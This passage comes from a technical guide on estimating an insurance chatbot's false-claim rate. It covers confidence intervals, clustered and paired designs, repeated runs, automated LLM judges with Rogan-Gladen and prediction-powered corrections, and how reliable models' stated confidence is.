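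But synthetic cases don't always skew results in the same direction, and they can themselves cause a model to fail. Li and Liu tested their models on 160 synthetic texts and 80 extracts from real company reports. On the synthetic texts, the model tuned on 3,500 examples got stuck repeating itself, which made its false-claim rate look too low.

Without weights, the insurer can still report an error rate for each group and calculate the overall rate for several plausible mixtures. If the model is wrong on 3% of ordinary questions and 15% of rare ones, the overall rate is 3.6% when 5% of questions are rare, and 5.4% when 20% are. Once real users have tried the service in a trial, their questions should replace the synthetic ones.

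### How precise a rate is

In the policy test, 12 of the 400 ordinary responses (3%) contained a false claim. The simplest way to calculate a 95% interval is to estimate the standard error from this measured rate, then add and subtract 1.96 standard errors. This gives a range of 1.3% to 4.7%. The method works poorly for low rates. If the test found no false claims, the standard error would be zero, and the interval would imply that the model never makes them.

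The Wilson interval avoids this. It takes each possible true rate r, calculates the standard error that r would produce, and keeps r if the measured rate p lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. With n responses and z = 1.96, its limits are

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For 12 in 400, the Wilson interval is 1.7% to 5.2%. It extends further above 3% than below, which makes sense because a rate can't fall below zero. *Humanity's First Exam* uses Wilson intervals for models that solved all 136 question sets at least once, and puts the lower limit of their true rate at 97.3% rather than 100%.

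With the same measured rate of 3%, a larger test narrows the interval slowly:

| Responses | With a false claim | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| 400 | 12 | 1.7% to 5.2% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 2.1% to 4.3% |
| 4,000 | 120 | 2.5% to 3.6% |

For most purposes, going from 100 responses to 400 is well worth the money, but going from 1,000 to 4,000 usually isn't. These intervals account only for random variation in the sample, not for mistakes by the person or judge who marks the responses.

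When a test of n responses finds no errors, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit of 3/n on the true error rate. With 300 clean responses, the limit is 1%. A model with a true error rate of r gives n clean responses with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, and 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A model with a true rate above 1% would therefore give 300 clean responses less than one time in 20.

The rule is useful for disputed claims, where the insurer may have few cases with a settled outcome. If it has 60 and the model gets them all right, the model's true error rate could still be 5%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the insurer would need about 3,000 verdicts without a mistake, which is rarely practical.

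### When responses share a document

All these sums assume independent responses. Suppose that the insurer instead wrote five questions about each of 80 policy documents. If the system misreads a table in one document, it may get several of the five wrong, so the 400 responses contain less information than 400 unrelated ones would. With m questions per document and a correlation of ρ between errors on the same document, the effective number of responses is

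n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 400 / (1 + 4 × 0.2) ≈ 222

for a correlation of 0.2. The Wilson interval for a 3% rate widens to between 1.4% and 6.2%.

The correlation within clusters varies widely between tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for such clusters. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the ordinary one, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.5. On RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage, the correct standard error was 10% larger than the ordinary one, which implies a correlation of about 0.1.

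The insurer can calculate the correct standard error without knowing the correlation. It scores each response 1 if it contains a false claim and 0 if not, and subtracts the average score from each. It then adds up the differences for each document, squares each total and sums the squares. The standard error is the square root of that sum, divided by n.

Clustering matters most for the per-claim rate in summaries. A hundred summaries with 30 claims each contain 3,000 claims, but if the correlation between claims in the same summary is 0.1, they give only about as much precision as 770 independent claims. Adding summaries would help much more than making them longer. For policy questions, the simplest remedy is to ask one question per document, if the insurer has enough documents.

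Many testers get their confidence intervals wrong. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so the correct intervals would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

### Comparing two systems

The objection about size has more force when the insurer has to choose between two systems. Suppose one has a true false-claim rate of 3% and the other 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of finding one where none exists, the insurer needs

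n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

questions per system, where d is the difference (0.02) and V is the variance of the difference for one question. If each system answers its own random questions, V is 0.03 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0766, and n comes to about 1,500.

If both systems answer the same questions, the insurer can compare them pair by pair. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't distinguish the systems, so only the others count. Write b for the share of questions on which only the first system is wrong and c for the share on which only the second is wrong. Then

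V = b + c − (b − c)²

If both are wrong on 2% of questions, b is 1% and c is 3%. V falls to 0.0396, so the insurer needs about 780 questions, roughly half as many. The saving is smaller if the two share fewer errors. If both are wrong on only 1% of questions, the insurer needs about 1,170.

Miller recommends paired comparison wherever possible because it improves precision without extra questions. He also suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example that needs 969 to detect a 3-point difference. That figure is a mistake, since the formula gives 727 with the example's stated correlation of 0.5. Miller also assumes that difficulty varies evenly from questions a model never gets right to ones it always does. With false-claim rates near 5%, the variance is lower, so the insurer could detect a 3-point difference with fewer questions.

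If even 780 questions are too many, the insurer can accept that it won't detect a 2-point difference. It can test both systems on 400 questions, reject either one if its rate is too high, and, if both pass, choose the cheaper one.

### Asking the same question again

A model usually picks each token partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently on another try. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes putting the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. Staff marked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand, on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were reliable, but in a handful of cases they were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

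Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how common this is. Answers can also vary from day to day because the model or its sources have changed, as well as by chance. To measure only the variation due to chance, the insurer should repeat its questions on the same day with the system unchanged.

*Humanity's First Exam* measures the effect of chance on a larger scale. The researchers asked each of 18 models 544 questions six times. The questions form 136 sets of four, each with an original and three close variants, such as a change of names or layout. If a model gets c of its six answers to a question right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all right is

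C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to pick four answers from c. That is 1 for six right answers, but only 1/3 for five. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a set gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. If errors had been independent and equally likely on every answer, that average would have been about 60%. It was higher because the errors tended to recur on the same questions. Across all the models, on average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it got right only some of the time.

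The researchers chose questions that at least one model had failed, and more than half involve images, so these percentages don't carry over to insurance. Not every service needs the stricter measure. The single-try rate matters to a customer who asks once. Consistency matters more for disputed claims, because two customers with the same burst pipe should get the same verdict.

For the overall false-claim rate, repeats help less than new questions. Miller splits the variance of a measured rate into two parts:

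variance = (between-question variance + within-question variance / K) / n

where n is the number of questions and K the number of runs of each. Repeats reduce only the second part. Suppose the insurer's model has a 60% chance of a false claim on 5% of the questions and never makes one on the rest. Its average rate is again 3%, the between-question variance is 0.0171 and the within-question variance is 0.0120. Running 400 questions five times produces 2,000 responses, but is only as precise as running about 600 different questions once.

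Repeated runs are still useful on a smaller set because they show which errors are consistent across runs. Five runs per question may be enough for this if the tester has a good statistical model. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), estimates from five runs per task closely followed results from 80.

Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are, makes its answers more repeatable. Miller advises against doing this in a test unless the company will deploy the model that way. In one of his examples, a model is right 67% of the time at its normal temperature and 75% at zero, so a test at zero would overstate the accuracy customers get at the normal temperature.

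### The fixed set and the wider class of questions

How much repeats help also depends on which rate the insurer wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all the potential questions similar to them.

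The two can have the same estimate but different uncertainty. With the model from the last example and 400 questions, the measured false-claim rate would typically fall within these distances of the true one, 95% of the time:

| Runs per question | Rate on these 400 questions | Rate on all similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.1 points | ±1.7 points |
| 5 | ±0.5 points | ±1.4 points |
| 50 | ±0.2 points | ±1.3 points |

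With enough runs, the insurer could learn almost exactly how often the model makes false claims on its 400 questions. It would still be uncertain about the rate on future customers' questions, because a different 400 might have been harder or easier. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on a fixed test even when the evidence is too weak to conclude that they differ on the wider class of questions the test represents.

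For a release decision, the insurer needs the rate on the wider class of questions. The Wilson interval is suitable because it accounts for the uncertainty from sampling the questions. The fixed-set rate is useful for narrower jobs, such as checking whether a new prompt has changed the results on the same 400 questions.

Keller and colleagues also tried a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, on 22 language models and three public benchmarks. It estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each language model, and often gives narrower intervals for the wider class. However, it requires extra assumptions about how difficulty varies, and an insurer with one system and 400 questions can probably do without it.

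The method can, however, distinguish between tasks that have the same average score. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one with questions about small tables and the other about whether arguments were valid. On the table task, the models' results varied more from question to question but were more consistent when they repeated the same question. The insurer should spend its checking budget on new questions if its policy questions behave like the table task, but repeated runs are more useful if they behave like the argument task.

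With any of these methods, the results apply only to the kinds of requests the insurer sampled. If all 400 questions came from home insurance customers, even a very narrow interval gives no assurance about the model's answers on motor policies.

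## Whether an automated judge can count false claims

A person needs about 33 hours to check 400 responses at five minutes each. A judge, which is a language model that decides whether another model's claims are false, could check 10,000 overnight. But judges make mistakes, and the insurer can't know how many unless people check some of the same responses, so it needs human labels either way. A good judge reduces the number of labels needed, but when false claims are rare, it has to be very accurate before it saves much work.

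### Splitting a response into claims

The labelling procedure is the same for a person and a judge:

1. Split the response into claims that can be checked one at a time.
2. Find the evidence for each claim in the policy wording, the claim file or the customer's record.
3. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

A policy answer counts as false if the evidence contradicts at least one of its claims. In a summary, an unverifiable claim also counts as an error. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses similar labels and adds an "irrelevant" label, which would suit sentences like "Thank you for your patience".

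The splitting rule can greatly change the per-claim rate. Suppose the model writes, "Your home policy covers burst pipes up to $10,000, with an excess of $500, and renews on 1 June," but the excess (the part of a loss that the customer pays) is really $750. The rate is 100% if the whole sentence counts as one claim, and 25% if the cover, the limit, the excess and the date count as separate claims. A finer split might add "the customer has a home policy", "the policy has an excess" and "the policy has a renewal date", which would lower the rate to 14% without making the answer any more accurate.

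Splitting can also multiply errors. If the policy doesn't cover burst pipes, the stated limit and excess are wrong as well, so one mistake counts as three false claims. The per-response rate stays the same under any of these rules. The insurer should use that rate for the release decision, and use per-claim rates only to compare models under one fixed splitting rule.

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) argues that when labellers give one verdict on a whole response instead of splitting it into claims, correct content hides isolated errors. Its splitter copies claims word for word so that it can't correct a mistake while rephrasing it. Automatic splitters can be quite faithful. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims from one splitter and found one that misstated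 the response and 13 others that made no sense without the surrounding text.

Deciding what counts as a claim is harder. *MedScore* (2025) compares several splitters on medical answers. One of them, FActScore, produced the most claims, but in a hand check of only three responses, 81.3% of its claims were invalid. Another, VeriScore, found no claims in 44 of 300 responses, although these were rewritten doctors' answers that should each have contained at least one. The insurer should therefore read a few dozen split responses before trusting any per-claim rate. *DecMetrics* (2025) automates one test of completeness, which is to put the claims back together and check whether they still imply the original text.

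The action log is the evidence for claims about what the model has done, such as "I've updated your address". *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent's errors included reporting items that weren't in the customer's cart and quoting wrong prices. To find such errors, a labeller has to compare what the agent said with the cart and its tool results.

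### Labelling rules and agreement between labellers

The insurer needs written rules for cases where sensible people would disagree. Is "about $500" right if the excess is $495? Is "this is probably covered" false if the claim isn't covered? Does a correct statement count as false if it leaves out the relevant exclusion? The rules can settle these questions either way, as long as everyone follows them.

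As with the reference answers, two people should work separately and a third should settle disagreements. The two labellers shouldn't see each other's labels or the judge's. The share of labels on which they agree is a poor measure of their reliability when false claims are rare. Suppose two clerks label 400 responses, and each marks 12 as false, but only six of these are the same. They agree on 388 responses, or 97%, yet each clerk confirms only half of the errors that the other found. Cohen's kappa (κ) allows for agreement by chance:

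κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who each picked 3% of responses at random would agree on 0.03² + 0.97² = 94.2% of them. The observed agreement is 97.0%, so κ is (0.970 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942), or about 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

People do disagree this much in practice. Two labellers read 80 of the coffee agent's conversations for Zhang and colleagues and agreed on 90% of them, with a κ of 0.61. One found defects in 15 conversations, a rate of 19%, and the other in nine, a rate of 11%, with eight in common. Most of the disagreements were real defects that one labeller had missed, so a single labeller will tend to undercount.

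Agreement also depends on what people are asked to judge. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two people labelled 150 examples and reached a κ of 0.79 on whether a response contained a hallucination, but 0.63 on whether two prompts meant the same thing.

Resolving disagreements between two labellers won't catch errors they share. The same problem arises if people review only the cases where they disagree with a judge. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), on invented content in computer code, reports that its judge caught 93% of the hallucinations in 138 hand-labelled responses. The labels were blind at first, but the researchers then re-examined every disagreement with the judge. This can correct human mistakes, but any label that changes moves towards the judge's verdict, so 93% may be slightly too high.

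When an automated judge disagrees with human labels, the judge is sometimes right. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two adjudicators reviewed summaries on which the original human labels and two models disagreed. They often sided with the models when the models gave reasons and pointed to the exact words at fault. However, the adjudicators agreed with each other only 83% to 87% of the time, and persuasive reasons may have swayed them. To guard against this, the insurer could have its adjudicator also review a random sample of the cases on which everyone agreed.

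### The mistakes judges make

A judge's sensitivity is the share of false responses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound responses that it passes. A judge can do well on one and badly on the other.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares GPT-5 mini's labels with human ones on 1,853 answers to TruthfulQA questions. The judge missed only four of 873 wrong answers, but it also flagged 83 of 980 right ones, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. It agreed with people 95.3% of the time, which sounds excellent. But nearly half of those answers were wrong. If the insurer used the same judge on policy answers of which 3% were false, it would flag

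0.03 × 99.5% + 0.97 × 8.5% ≈ 11.2%

of them, almost four times the true rate, and about three in four flags would be mistaken.

In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), GPT judges missed 90.7% of a mental health chatbot's hallucinations, and the same approach missed 98.4% on a second dataset. The researchers blame a lack of subject-specific guidance rather than the size of the models.

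A judge's accuracy can also vary with the type of error. Li and Liu checked their automatic detector of invented financial figures against human labels. It missed 1.1% of overt errors but 46.6% of bare amounts, such as "3.3 billion", that had no basis in the source. The detector would therefore catch a smaller share of errors overall if a new model made fewer overt errors and more of the subtle kind. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), one judge matched human labels on all 200 examples when the task was only to distinguish refusals from invented answers, but on 83.3% in a harder labelling task.

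*Beyond Final Answers* (2026) reports that a judge caught 92.2% of the hallucinations that people found in records of agents' actions. But the judge also flagged 36 correct records, and κ was only 0.46. The insurer can't assume that its own judge will match the sensitivity and specificity found in any of these studies, so it should measure both for each of its task types.

Using several judges may help less than it seems to. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate the criticisms in human and AI reviews of 82 research papers. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of the points they raised, compared with 3% for pairs of people. Reviewing papers isn't the same as checking policy answers, but the result suggests that three judges may miss the same errors. (It also gives an idea of what expert labels cost. The scientists spent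 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms, or nearly ten minutes each.)

### Correcting the flag rate

If the insurer knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can work back from the share of responses the judge flags to the share that are really false. Write r for the true false-claim rate, f for the flag rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. The judge flags some false responses and, by mistake, some sound ones:

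f = r × Se + (1 − r) × (1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms in r gives f = r × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), and therefore

r = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Suppose the insurer's judge has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.97. If it flags 5% of responses, the estimated true rate is 0.02 / 0.67 = 3.0%. If it flags 8%, the estimate is 0.05 / 0.67 = 7.5%.

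This judge's raw flag rate is too high when the true rate is below about 9%, because its false alarms outnumber the false claims it misses, and too low when the true rate is higher. The flag rate also understates differences. It rose by 3 points in the example, while the true rate rose by 4.5.

At low rates, the estimate depends heavily on specificity:

| Specificity | True rate if the judge flags 5% | True rate if the judge flags 8% |
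|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 1.5% | 6.1% |
| 0.97 | 3.0% | 7.5% |
| 0.98 | 4.4% | 8.8% |

At a flag rate of 5%, a one-percentage-point error in specificity changes the estimate by about half. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. The estimate would be 3.5% if sensitivity were 0.60 rather than 0.70, and 2.6% if it were 0.80.

So the insurer needs a precise figure for specificity, and that takes many human labels. Suppose people label 400 random responses and find 12 false and 388 sound. If the judge passes 97% of the sound ones, the 95% Wilson interval for its specificity is 94.8% to 98.3%. If the judge flags 5% of all responses, that uncertainty alone means the actual rate of false claims could be anywhere from zero to 4.8%. To know the specificity to within 1 percentage point, the insurer would need about 1,100 labels on sound responses. But with that many human labels on random responses, it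 could measure a 3% false-claim rate to within 1 point without any judge.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate, which in this notation is

[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where n is the number of responses that only the judge has labelled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of sound and false responses that people have labelled. The insurer can shrink the first term by running the judge on more responses, but only more human labels will shrink the other two. With 400 human labels and a judge that has read another 9,600 responses, the specificity term accounts for about three-quarters of the variance. The 95% interval is about 2.8 points either side of the estimate. If the insurer ignored the judge and used only its 400 human labels, the interval would be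 about 1.7 points either side, so this judge makes the estimate worse.

Lee and colleagues also work out when the judge helps. With many human labels and an unlimited supply of judged responses, the corrected rate is more precise than the human labels alone if

r(1 − r) × (Se + Sp − 1)² > r × Se(1 − Se) + (1 − r) × Sp(1 − Sp)

For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, both must be above about 85% if half of all responses are false, and above 97.3% if only 3% are. None of the seven judges tested on people's preferences between chatbot answers met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier test.

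### Prediction-powered inference

A different method, prediction-powered inference, makes better use of the same labels. It doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity. Instead, it measures how far the judge's average is from the human average on a small random sample, then subtracts that difference from the judge's average on everything else:

estimate = judge's rate on the unlabelled responses − (judge's rate − human rate) on the labelled ones

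Suppose the judge flags 5% of the 9,600 unlabelled responses as false. Of the 400 labelled responses, it flags 20 (5%), while people found 12 false (3%). Subtracting this 2-point difference from the judge's 5% gives an estimate of 3.0%. The correction uses only the judge's average error, so the insurer doesn't need to know why the judge is wrong.

The basic version trusts the judge too much if its labels are noisy. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and adjusts it by a fraction λ of what the judge suggests:

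estimate = human rate on the labelled responses + λ × (judge's rate on the unlabelled responses − judge's rate on the labelled ones)

Suppose instead that the judge flags 6% of the human-labelled responses and 5% of the rest. The labelled sample probably contains slightly more errors than the rest, so the estimate should be a little lower than the human rate of 3%. With λ at 0.4, it is 3% − 0.4 × 1% = 2.6%. The method calculates λ from how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones. If they are unrelated, λ is near zero and the estimate stays close to the human rate.

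Here is how wide the 95% intervals would typically be with 400 random human labels among 10,000 responses, when the true rate is 3%:

| Method | Judge with sensitivity 70%, specificity 97% | Judge with sensitivity 93%, specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 400 human labels, no judge | ±1.7 points | ±1.7 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±2.8 points | ±1.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.0 points | ±1.1 points |
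| PPI++ | ±1.4 points | ±1.0 points |

With the weaker judge, only PPI++ improves on the human labels alone. All three corrections work well with the stronger one.

### Which correction to use

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) supports the order of the methods in that table. It proves that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples whenever the judge is imperfect but better than chance, and that for yes-or-no labels no standard method can beat PPI++ with the best λ. The paper also tests the methods on 414 to 494 human choices between pairs of chatbot answers, using a tenth of the choices as the labelled sample. The 90% intervals from PPI++ had a total width of 27 to 30 percentage points, while those from Rogan-Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide and so gave almost no information.

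*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a slightly different task, testing whether a model's failure rate is below a set limit. Prediction-powered methods usually detected an acceptable model more often than the researchers' own test, which uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity. They still consider their test useful for finding out what is wrong with a judge and choosing a better one. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. The insurer can report sensitivity and specificity to describe the judge and still use PPI++ to estimate the rate.

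Rogan-Gladen can remain accurate when the true rate of false claims changes. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled responses are a random sample of the ones being measured. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the labels come from an older batch with a different false-claim rate, while Rogan-Gladen doesn't, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose the insurer's labels date from when the rate was 3%, and the rate has since risen to 8%. The judge with 70% sensitivity and 97% specificity now flags 8.4% of responses. Rogan-Gladen correctly estimates 8%, but the basic prediction-powered estimate is 6.4% and the PPI++ estimate is only 4.3%.

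A judge may find one model's errors harder to spot than another's, so reusing one set of labeled responses for every model the insurer considers may give misleading results. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used two judges to compare two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions. For one of the judges, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's, which is hardly better than chance. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Rogan-Gladen with shared labels put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

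These were small models and a very poor judge, so the insurer's results should be less extreme. But the correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a low value magnifies any mismatch between the old labels and the new responses. For a release decision, the insurer should label a fresh random sample of the chosen model's own responses and use PPI++. It can use Rogan-Gladen only when it has just the old labels and good reason to think the judge makes the same mistakes as before.

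The correction is needed even when a judge agrees closely with people. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated comparisons with no real difference. At a κ of 0.81, which many researchers would call almost perfect, tests on a judge's raw yes-or-no labels still found a false difference about 37% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. For rating scales, the risk was highest when agreement was high, probably because a consistent judge has little random error, so even a small bias looks statistically significant.

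### A judge that flagged nothing

No correction will help if the judge's findings are never counted. The coffee-ordering agent that Zhang and colleagues studied had a built-in judge and an automatic gate, which passed or failed each conversation. In one batch, the gate caught two of the nine recurring problems that human reviewers found. In a batch of 100 conversations, it flagged none of the 23 defects that people confirmed. Its estimated catch rate, pooled over several batches, was about 18%. The counts are small (the 95% interval for two out of nine is 6% to 55%), and the test conversations deliberately included many of the complicated orders on which the agent was most likely to fail.

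Most of the failure came from how the judge and the gate were set up. The judge could score a conversation only on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised the reply. It also wrote free-text notes about suspected bugs for 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming an order, and the judge marked 113 of those 114 conversations down for brand voice. Neither the notes nor the scores affected the gate, because the developers had set it to fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule.

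The study is therefore weaker evidence that language models can't spot errors than its title suggests. The judge may have detected many of the defects, though the notes don't show how many it would have caught with a better form. The system did best on errors visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic. It did worst on errors that appear only when several turns are compared, such as an agent confirming an order after the customer has mentioned an allergy to something in it. The insurer's judge should be given the whole conversation, the documents and the action log, along with a category for each kind of error that matters.

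The zero also shows where the Rogan-Gladen correction fails. With f = 0, the numerator is Sp − 1, which is never positive, so the formula cannot give a positive rate for any judge that is better than chance. In the batch with 23 confirmed defects, the gate caught none and raised no false alarms, so its estimated sensitivity is 0, its estimated specificity is 1, and the formula gives 0/0. A gate like this would give the same result for a perfect agent and a terrible one, and only human review can distinguish them.

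A low but positive flag rate from such a judge is nearly as hard to use. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.20 and perfect specificity flags 10% of responses, the true rate is 50%. If its specificity is 0.95 and it flags the same share, the true rate is 33%. Zhang and colleagues hadn't measured specificity, so they offer such figures only as illustrations.

### When a judge is good enough

The most useful single measure is the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones, written ρ². For yes-or-no labels,

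ρ² = r(1 − r) × (Se + Sp − 1)² / ( f(1 − f) )

With m human labels among N responses in total, PPI++ gives about the same precision as this many human labels would on their own:

m / ( 1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N) )

When the true rate of false claims is 3%, the squared correlation (ρ²) between the judge's verdicts and the human labels is 0.27 for a judge with 70% sensitivity and 97% specificity. If that judge scores 10,000 responses and people label 400 of them, the estimated rate is about as precise as one from 540 human labels alone. For a judge with 93% sensitivity and 99% specificity, ρ² is 0.68, and the same 400 labels give the precision of about 1,150. At five minutes a label, the first judge saves the insurer 12 hours and the second saves 63. Writing and testing the first judge's instructions may take longer than the 12 hours it saves.

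Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and says that below 0.2 a judge isn't worth using. The insurer could get its weaker judge to 0.4 by raising specificity from 97% to 98.5%, or sensitivity from 70% to nearly 90%. So if the judge often flags sound answers for being hedged or incomplete, the insurer should fix that first.

The same judge can be good enough for one task type and not for another. If 30% of verdicts on disputed claims were wrong, rather than 3%, a judge with 70% sensitivity and 97% specificity would have a ρ² of 0.53, and labelling 100 of 2,000 verdicts would give an estimate about as precise as 200 labels would without the judge. This assumes the judge is as accurate on disputed claims as on others, although disputed claims are harder. Where the insurer already knows the right verdict, it hardly needs a judge, because it can compare the model's verdict with the right one.

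Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it assesses can at best halve the number of human labels needed, and they found smaller savings in practice. This limit applies to the weaker judge in the example, because it mislabels 3.8% of responses while the model makes false claims in only 3%. To save more labels, a judge needs some advantage over the model, such as access to the reference answer or the exact page of the policy.

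Arawjo advises collecting at least 30 human labels for each condition, and never fewer than 15. Even 30 is far too few when errors are rare. If 3% of responses are false, there is a 40% chance that 30 random ones include no false response, in which case the insurer would learn nothing about the judge's sensitivity. For a rate of around 3%, the insurer should plan on about 400 labels. The margin of error would then be 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points with the judges above, and a still usable 1.7 points if the judge turns out to be worthless.

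People have to label a random sample, because if they label only the responses that the judge flagged, they won't see the errors it missed. As with the prompt, the insurer should tune the judge's instructions on separate cases, not on the 400. If the judge or its instructions change, the insurer has to run it on the labelled responses again. Free software such as Arawjo's evalstats and the GLIDE library can do the calculations. GLIDE, described in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), can also handle separate strata and clustered responses.

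A judge that is too inaccurate to count false claims may still be good at finding them. In the example with 3% false responses, the judge with 70% sensitivity would flag about 480 of the 9,600 unlabelled responses, and about 200 of those would contain a false claim. A clerk would have to read roughly 6,700 randomly chosen responses to find as many. The insurer can use the flagged responses to see what goes wrong and fix the prompt, as long as it keeps them out of the random sample.

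## Measuring overconfidence on each task type

The insurer's labelled test responses show how often the model is wrong. To measure overconfidence, the insurer also needs a confidence figure for each response. It can ask the model to state one, read the probabilities of the answer's tokens, or ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. It should test whichever method its staff or software will rely on after release.

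### Asking the model for a number

Asking costs only a few extra tokens. The main weakness is that models use only a handful of numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three favourite numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings. GPT-5.2 stated 95 for 42% of its answers and was right on 85% of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68% of its answers and was right on 79% of those. Since Gemini was right on 78% of all its answers, a rating of 100 said almost nothing about whether an answer was right. (The paper also gives Gemini an AUROC of 0.79, which is hard to square with those figures.)

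Small models can be more overconfident than larger ones. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

Changing the rating scale can help a little. For every model Dai and Wang tried, ratings from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better than ratings from 0 to 100. The gain for GPT-5.2 was small, from 0.92 to 0.95 on a measure where 1 means the ratings lose no information. A scale from 60 to 100 gave worse results because the models still chose mostly ratings near the top.

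The insurer can ask for the confidence number along with the answer or in a second request. Asking for both together is cheaper, but mentioning confidence in the prompt may change the answer. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found another reason to separate the requests. In three small open models, they looked for one pattern of internal activity that tracked accuracy and another that tracked stated confidence. When the models only rated their confidence, the two patterns were weakly aligned (a cosine similarity of 0.26, where 1 is identical and −1 is opposite). When the models solved the problem and rated their confidence in the same response, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. But in the first condition the models never wrote an answer, so the experiment didn't quite test asking for confidence afterwards.

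In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) showed four models, including GPT-4o, their own answers to multiple-choice questions and had them rate their confidence on a ten-level scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' token probabilities did.

A model's confidence in somebody else's answer is even less useful. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) had five small open models rate answers they were given. The models rated correct answers only 5.6 points higher than plausible wrong ones, while changing how a correct answer was written could move its rating by 11 points. Even if a model rates its own verdicts reasonably well, the insurer should test it separately before using it to rate a clerk's verdicts.

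### Token probabilities

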